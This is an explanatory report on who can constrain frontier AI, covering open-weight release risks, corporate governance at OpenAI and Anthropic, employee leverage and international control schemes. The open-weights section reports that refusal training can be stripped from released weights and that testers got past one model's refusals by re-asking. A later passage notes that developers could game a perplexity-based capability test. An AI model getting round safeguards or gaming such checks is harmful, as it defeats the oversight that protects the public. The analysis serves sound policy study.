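Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would accept open models from every developer and keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. It also promised that users would not need Nvidia hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it. Jensen Huang made these promises in a blog post two months before he briefly stepped down as chief executive. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported concern that his successor might not share his enthusiasm for open models, which showed how much the promises depended on him.

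Nvidia would gain only limited power over models that already exist. It couldn't delete copies people have downloaded, and developers could publish elsewhere, such as on Alibaba's ModelScope. It could have more influence over what users see first. The site might recommend Nvidia's own models, or make it easier to run a model on Nvidia chips than on AMD's.

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. In a wider investigation that began under President Biden, officials are examining, among other things, whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment. The inquiries may lead to no action.

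Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*. If the department allowed the purchase on condition that the site stayed neutral, Nvidia's promises would become a conduct remedy, and somebody would have to check the site's recommendations and default settings for years.

### A release that nobody can reverse

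The main drawback of publishing weights is that no one can stop the model's use afterwards. The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline with its letter of June 2026, but no letter could have taken GLM-5.2 offline, even if Z.ai had wanted to cooperate, because anyone might have kept a copy of the weights.

A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban users and repair a safeguard that fails. AISI points out that none of this works reliably once others can run the model on private machines. Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo this training easily. AISI did not need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because the model refused cyber tasks only occasionally and the testers could get past a refusal by asking again.

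The danger is already practical. Software makers sometimes publish a security fix before they send it to users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might do this too, but its developer would have a chance to notice and cut off the customer.

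Delangue argues that systems able to stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies in The Next Web's article that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can respond. The case for releasing weights is stronger for models whose abilities are already widespread, since withholding one more copy would achieve little. It is much weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability.

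Developers can keep some control by waiting before they release a model's weights. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a developer could lengthen it by selling access to a model for some months first. A government could also require independent tests before developers release the weights of the most capable models. The US government could impose such a rule on Nvidia or Meta, but would need the Chinese government's help to apply it to Moonshot or Z.ai. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open models so far.

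## Can charters, outside overseers and employees constrain company leaders?

Charters, outside overseers and employees can constrain the leaders of an AI company, but so far they have rarely changed what it trains. The most effective checks came from people the company could not easily dismiss or replace. OpenAI's staff forced its board to reinstate its chief executive in 2023, and two state attorneys general helped stop the company from leaving its non-profit's control in 2025.

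### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing. The non-profit's board fully controlled the subsidiary. Investors had no votes and their profits were capped. OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat.

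On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had a clear legal right to do this without the investors' approval. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

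The directors had authority over OpenAI, but the company depended on its researchers' knowledge and Microsoft's data centres, and it could have lost both. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors weakened their position by giving staff almost no evidence for their decision. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. A dismissal with better reasons might have lasted, so the case does not prove that a non-profit board can never remove a popular chief executive.

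### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to deal with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. It dropped this part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both. Former employees and charities had campaigned against the plan, but the attorneys general could have taken OpenAI to court.

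OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation keeps control through a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

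OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Nearly all the Foundation's other directors sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves.

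The attorneys general can enforce these commitments, but they can also agree to change them. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price. The public would then depend on the two attorneys general, both elected officials, to refuse a large employer's request.

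Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, sued to enforce its original purpose. He accused its leaders of betraying the charity for private gain. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk owned a competitor, which made him poorly suited to represent the public.

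### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gives an outside body the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a group of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The company must also notify the trust before certain major changes. But the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees thought Amodei was taking reckless risks, they would have to persuade their four directors to dismiss him or replace them with people who would. They would probably need all four votes, because the founders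 control the election of the other three directors.

A vacancy could prevent the trust's directors from outvoting the rest of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October. The six remaining directors included Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The trust's three directors could at most tie with the other three, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

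The trustees' backgrounds also affect how they would use their power. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research centre, but by October only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained. The other trustees were then Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members could still hire technical advisers, but they might find it hard to contradict Anthropic's researchers about a dangerous model.

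### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes, so it designed the trust to let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change it or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, also describes this rising threshold.

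Critics saw this as a serious weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's shareholders disliked. Outsiders could not check because the company had not published the details. According to loops, the trust agreement was still secret in October 2026. Loops found no provision in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, so any such provision had to be in the agreement.

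Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see the history of Ben & Jerry's as a reason for what they call a "kill switch". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the occupied territory. Fried and Reiter conclude that the independent board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission.

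A kill switch could remove good guardians as easily as the badly chosen ones their warning concerns. Suppose the trust's directors delayed a model for six months at a cost of $20 billion. Even if the delay had prevented a disaster, investors wouldn't see what had been avoided, and could call the delay a mistake and vote to abolish the trust. A high voting threshold makes this harder, but it gives the founders or a few companies more influence if they hold enough shares to block or approve the change.

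### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 protected the trust from public investors but gave the founders power over board seats. Before the listing, holders of certain preferred shares elected one director. Now the founders choose every director the trust does not, through a special share known as Class F, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lichtenberg notes that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which would not reduce the Class F share's votes.

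A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote this share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Without a majority, the share generally follows the split among ordinary shareholders. Four founders could therefore outvote Amodei and two allies, which is a real check on his power, but all seven are insiders.

The founders' special vote can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company buys back the share for nothing, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would still appoint its directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the others. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, carried by The Standard, reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. This makes it harder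 for a new shareholder to take over quickly, and might make the trust more powerful than it is now.

In the meantime, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust with help from employees, who have a special class of shares for voting on limited matters. The number of votes each employee gets depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, Anthropic has moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to founders and staff. Employees who have given up much of their financial interest may judge a safety dispute more fairly than investors would, but they still work for the founders.

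Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee. In October, its two members were Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, both directors whom the trust had elected. Fan and Nguyen, two American law professors, want corporate law to require such a committee at every AI start-up. This would prevent companies from abolishing theirs. But it would add little outside control if company leaders chose the members or could ignore their advice.

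### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. As quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advance faster than the safeguards. One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic the way Ulysses was bound to the mast, so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

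But Anthropic could release itself from its commitment, because its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise to pause. Under the new policy, it would consider delaying dangerous work if it had a significant lead, but not if a competitor was close behind. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish safety plans and regular reports on risks.

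Anthropic argued that stopping while others continued might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then lead the field. The argument is reasonable, and stopping would have been wrong for a company that truly believed it. But the pledge was meant to withstand that same competitive pressure. The episode suggests that a company will probably abandon its own rule once its leaders believe that following it would put a rival ahead.

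California's SB 53 now makes such rules slightly harder to ignore. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

On the day of the listing, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. Amodei may mean only that he would delay a particular unsafe model, but nobody outside the company can make him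 do so.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for another organisation. In September 2026, Amodei proposed admitting such evaluators as the first of three steps towards a slower pace, and the only one Anthropic would take by itself. The other two were coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators.

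Both promises concerned access, not a right to stop a training run or a release. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's October prospectus repeated the commitment to evaluators but still made the broader slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. The evaluators' influence will depend on whether they can see unreleased models, training plans and accident records, and whether they are free to tell the public or a regulator what they find. If the company can end their contract, they may hesitate to speak out.

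Earlier evaluations show how limited outside evaluators' access can be. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, so METR learned more than it could have from the public product. But OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, and OpenAI kept control of decisions about the model.

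American meat inspectors have much more power. Federal employees work inside slaughterhouses, and a company cannot sell its meat without their mark of inspection. If the government withdraws its inspectors, the plant has to stop. An AI evaluator with comparable power would work for a public body, and companies would need its approval for each large training run or release. Meat inspection is easier because inspectors mostly know which diseases and hygiene failures to look for, while researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is dangerous.

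### Staff protests at Google and OpenAI

Employees have power over an AI company when it needs their skills and they can work elsewhere. Employees used this power for quite different purposes at Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023.

Google had agreed to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

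The protest won employees a decision in 2018 but gave them no right to take part in later ones. Other companies continued the work on Maven. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and that December the Pentagon launched an AI service for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model. By then technology companies had cut many jobs, and their leaders were much keener on military work.

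| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | About 4,000, a small share of staff | More than 700 of about 770 |
| Demand | End a military contract | Bring back the chief executive and replace the board |
| Threat | Some resignations and bad publicity | Nearly everyone leaving for Microsoft |
| Result | Google let the contract expire | Altman returned within five days |
| Lasting rights for staff | None | None |

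OpenAI's employees had the stronger threat. A competitor with money and computing power had already offered them jobs, and a mass departure could have destroyed most of OpenAI's value within days. Their letter also shows that employees do not necessarily use their power to promote caution, since they used it to defeat a non-profit board whose job was to put the mission before profit.

Staff who want slower development, as in the 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, face a harder problem than staff who want a contract ended or an executive reinstated, because one company cannot slow the whole industry by itself. If careful researchers resign in protest, their employer may replace them with less worried people. A joint refusal at several laboratories would be more effective, since no single developer would gain, but thousands of people with valuable shares would have to agree on when to stop.

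### Whistleblowers and unions

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and can sue if their employer retaliates. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

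SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on other whistleblower laws, and SB 53 does not protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper. A successful report gives the employee no power to stop the model. The attorney general might act on it, but SB 53 provides for fines, not a general power to block a release.

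Publicity can still change a company's behaviour. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this condition within days after journalists reported it. The practice was embarrassing and ending it cost little money, whereas delaying a new model might cost billions.

Unions could give staff a more permanent organisation. The Alphabet Workers Union has existed since 2021 but represents a small minority of Google's workforce and has no general right to bargain for the rest. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 about 300 employees in Google DeepMind's London office were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of Google's military work.

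Union recognition would not automatically give employees a say over military work or AI training. In Britain, a union that wins compulsory recognition can require bargaining only on pay, hours and holidays. American employers must also bargain over working conditions, but can usually refuse to negotiate about what products they make. A union could still organise a strike or publicise a dispute, and an employer could choose to give it wider rights.

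Workers with more common skills have less leverage. In 2025 more than 200 contractors who rated answers from Google's AI products lost their jobs amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Some said this was retaliation for trying to organise. Their work helped improve Gemini, but the contracting company could replace them more easily than Google could replace a leading researcher.

### What automation does to employees' power

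Automating AI research will probably weaken employees as a group. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to "close the loop", meaning its models would help build better ones. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and roughly $35 billion in revenue over the previous twelve months, or about $6.6 million per employee.

Suppose a laboratory needs all 1,000 of its engineers to keep training on schedule, and 400 threaten to leave. Their departure would delay training. If AI systems took over three-quarters of the work, the laboratory would need only 250 engineers, so the 600 who stayed could keep training on schedule.

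Each remaining employee might have more power. If only 50 people understand how to supervise the automated research, losing 20 of them could be as damaging as losing 400 was before. But the company would also have more money to keep them, and a small group is easier to select for loyalty. Their leverage would disappear if AI systems could also supervise the research, or if the company decided to go ahead without supervision.

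Automation could also reduce the number of people who know what the company is doing. In a laboratory with 1,000 engineers, many would notice a dangerous experiment and could report it. If 20 people run the same project, none of them may be willing to report it. Employee protections are therefore most useful while a laboratory still needs many people, and a formal right to a board seat would last longer than the informal power employees have because they can resign.

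### Worker seats on German boards

German companies provide good evidence on board seats for workers. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a law that had given workers a third of the seats on this board at nearly all stock corporations. A reform in August 1994 removed the requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep the worker seats.

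Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the reform. Age alone could explain a difference between them, so they also compared limited liability companies founded on either side of the same date. The reform had not changed the rules for those. In simplified form:

effect = (older − newer stock corporations) − (older − newer limited companies)

Suppose older stock corporations had €15 million more capital than newer ones, and the gap among limited companies was €5 million. The estimated effect of worker seats would be the difference, €10 million.

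The study found that worker seats raised the stock of fixed capital, such as buildings and machines, by roughly 40% to 50% in its main estimates, although the margin of error was wide. It was testing a common fear that owners would invest less if workers had more power, because workers might then demand a share of the returns. Companies with worker seats also outsourced less work. Wages did not rise noticeably, and there was no clear effect on profits.

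One explanation is that worker directors learned about the company's plans and could bargain over investment, which made cooperation easier. They could not have forced these changes, because shareholders' representatives held two-thirds of the seats. The estimate mostly covers fairly small companies in the 1990s and 2000s, many of them quite unlike an AI laboratory.

The study weakens the argument that giving workers board seats at AI companies would deter investors, but it provides no evidence that those seats would make AI development slower or safer. If employees at an AI company also wanted more investment, their directors might vote for larger data centres. Three employee directors on a board of nine would see training plans before the public did, but the other six could outvote them.

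Workers with board seats need a special voting rule to veto decisions. At Volkswagen, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, and German law requires a two-thirds majority there to build or move a factory, so they can block such a decision if they vote together. On the AI company's board of nine, requiring seven votes for a frontier training run would give the three employee directors the same power, because the other directors have only six votes.

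### Vetoes and information

The attorneys general had the clearest outside veto, but it covered OpenAI's charitable structure and not the training of models. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has more direct authority over releases, although its independence from the company is limited. Anthropic's trust may have a usable veto if its four directors agree and the founders and employees do not overrule it. No public dispute has tested this.

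| Arrangement | What it can stop | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Changes to OpenAI's charitable structure | Future attorneys general, by agreeing to changes |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Releases | The Foundation's board, by replacing its members |
| Anthropic's trust | Nothing directly, but it can replace most directors | Possibly founders and employees together |
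| Company safety policies | Whatever the company still wants to stop | The company |
| Embedded evaluators, as promised | Nothing without further powers | The company, by ending their access |
| Staff acting together | Almost anything, if enough of them would leave | The company, once it can replace them |
| Whistleblower protection | Nothing directly | Officials who do not act on a report |
| A third of board seats for workers | Nothing under majority voting | The other directors |

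OpenAI's staff had a veto in practice in 2023, but they were insiders with their own financial interests. Evaluators, whistleblowers and minority directors mainly obtain information. Their best chance of stopping a dangerous project is to tell someone with legal authority over it, and in most American states no official yet has the power to halt a training run.

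## Can countries share control of AI?

Countries can share control of AI, and the 27 members of the European Union already do in one respect. They allow the European Commission to fine developers that break the EU's rules on general-purpose models and to make them withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. But neither the United States nor China, where nearly all frontier developers are based, has given other countries a vote on what its companies train. For several years, the main American policy on AI abroad has been to limit who can buy AI chips.

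### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. It also restricted many of the machines that make such chips. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted their own exports of these machines.

When chips are scarce, cutting one country's purchases raises the share of others. Suppose chipmakers produce 10 million AI chips a year, of which American buyers get 6 million, Chinese buyers 2 million and everyone else 2 million. If export controls reduce Chinese purchases to 500,000 and American companies buy the rest, the American share rises from 60% to 75%. This moves resources from one country to another without creating shared control.

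Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have become more secretive about their machines. American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones, so the controls explain only part of the gap.

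Chinese developers say that chips hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

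Substitutes have weakened the controls but haven't replaced everything China lost. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei compensates by linking many weaker chips together. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a Huawei system with 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used about four times the electricity. In January 2026 Z.ai said it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. China also gets chips through smuggling, and Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into the country in 2024.

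The controls also brought customers to Huawei. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell them, and Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese open models stayed only about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The controls therefore seem to have limited how much Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve more than they have limited the quality of the models, though nobody can observe how good those models would have been without the controls.

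The Trump administration has loosened the rules on chip exports. In May 2025 it dropped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. A January 2026 rule lets the Commerce Department consider, case by case, licences to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the computing performance of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its American sales. The rule kept the presumption that licences for the newer Blackwell chips will be refused.

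China can retaliate because it refines most of the world's rare earths. In October 2025 it announced broad licence requirements for products containing them, then suspended most of the requirements for a year as part of a trade truce. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but the US and China have extended it by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Each country can hurt the other's AI industry, which gives them some reason to negotiate, but neither has gained a say in the other's decisions.

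### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for a bomb, license safer uses of atomic energy, and send inspectors everywhere. Baruch had adapted the plan from a report by a group that included David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority.

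Baruch added swift punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had the weapon. Five days after Baruch's proposal, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order, so that countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, then discuss controls.

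The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks deadlocked in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so he might have refused any terms. But any weaker country would have found the order of the steps hard to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the episode that radical schemes can attract wide support that soon fades. An AI treaty would have the same problem with the order of its steps if Chinese laboratories had to stop training while American ones kept their lead.

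### How Intelsat shared votes

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, came much closer to sharing control of a new technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes Intelsat's history and recommends its early form as a model for governing AI. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT, a private company Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

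The United States could have built the satellite system alone, and no ally had pressed it to share. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also expected that AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving mainly rich countries. Sharing was partly unavoidable, since other countries had to build or permit the ground stations.

Each country's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its support. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some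 decisions, including budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Besides votes, Intelsat gave its members satellite service, a return on the capital they invested, the right to own their ground stations, and free access to its inventions and technical data. Companies from member countries could also win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their prices and quality were competitive.

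The Europeans had accepted American dominance partly because the interim agreements provided for renegotiation. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979.

The treaty text in JAXA's *Article IX*, from a collection of space law kept by Japan's space agency, sets out the later voting rules. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. Suppose a board has twenty governors, each representing one country:

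| Country | Share of use | Votes after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 40% |
| B | 12% | 13% |
| C | 8% | 9% |
| D | 5% | 6% |
| Each of sixteen others | 1% | 2% |

Country A loses 19 percentage points of the vote, and each of the other nineteen countries gains one. This doubles the smallest countries' share but barely changes B's.

An important decision needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them. Countries A, B, C and D have 68%, so they can pass one together. The other nineteen governors have only 60% without A, so they can't reach two-thirds. But the treaty also let a decision pass if all governors except three supported it, whatever their votes. Under that rule, seventeen of the twenty governors can overrule A, and A needs three allies to stop them. The United States had previously been guaranteed a veto, but now nearly all the other governors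 could override it by acting together.

Intelsat is a less reassuring precedent for military technology. The armed forces kept their own satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Forethought accepts that AI's military uses are more important, which would make the United States less willing to share.

### What CERN's members control

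CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote regardless of how much it pays. Richer countries pay more, and Germany contributes about a fifth of the total. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, and it had 25 members by mid-2025. The council of member states approves the budget and research programme and appoints the director-general. Most decisions need a simple majority, though delegates try to agree first.

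CERN's council controls its own laboratory, not all of particle physics. Members can build their own accelerators, and countries outside CERN can do so without its permission. Even at CERN, collaborations of universities design and run the large experiments. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. These rules made sharing easier, but a laboratory working on dangerous AI might not be able to publish everything.

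CERN is also cheap by the standards of AI, at roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year (about $1.6 billion). The largest cloud and internet companies together spend more than that on AI infrastructure in a day. Governments that wanted a "CERN for AI" at the frontier would have to spend far more than they do on physics, or persuade private laboratories to join. To control AI development more widely, they would also have to restrict training elsewhere, which CERN never tried to do with accelerators.

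### A joint laboratory or an inspecting authority

Altman presented both options to OpenAI's staff in October 2026, among three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The first proposal was an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026).

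Sam Altman called the second of his three possible outcomes for AI the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had long talked about a CERN for AI. The main laboratories would merge or work under one organisation, which would supply models to member countries. In the third, a single developer would build self-improving AI, gain overwhelming economic power and cut its rivals off from chips. Altman said "Obviously I think that one's terrible", according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

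Infobae and The News write that Altman favoured the international authority, but Inc. Russia, a business news site that also relayed the report, describes OpenAI as undecided, with a choice due within a year. Altman also reportedly told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its competitors, and favouring an international authority does not require the company to slow down in the meantime.

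The IAEA's record shows the limits of international inspection. Since 1957 the agency has checked that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. If it finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where permanent members have a veto. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The agency also has no general right to inspect the weapons programmes of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. An AI authority with the same limits would be of little use, because its most important task would be to inspect laboratories in the United States and China.

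Inspectors also need something to measure. The IAEA can weigh uranium, and an AI authority could count chips or monitor the power that large data centres use. But better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing, so any limit on computing would need regular revision. In its late 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI prefers to set capability limits using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Inspectors would have to test every model on the same text, and a developer could train a model on that text to distort the score.

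The post calls for common standards among developers but does not propose an international body. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already planning a private standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Infobae compares with the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers. Meta and Nvidia opposed it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Other governments will have no vote in the authority, even if it works.

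### Forethought's draft treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the Intelsat idea into a draft treaty for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its author calls the note a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more private laboratories to develop AGI, and members would need permission to train any model outside the project using more than 10²⁷ operations.

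The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass them.

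Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to make major decisions alone. The note's main proposal prevents this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the nine founders, but the draft treaty at the end leaves that condition out.

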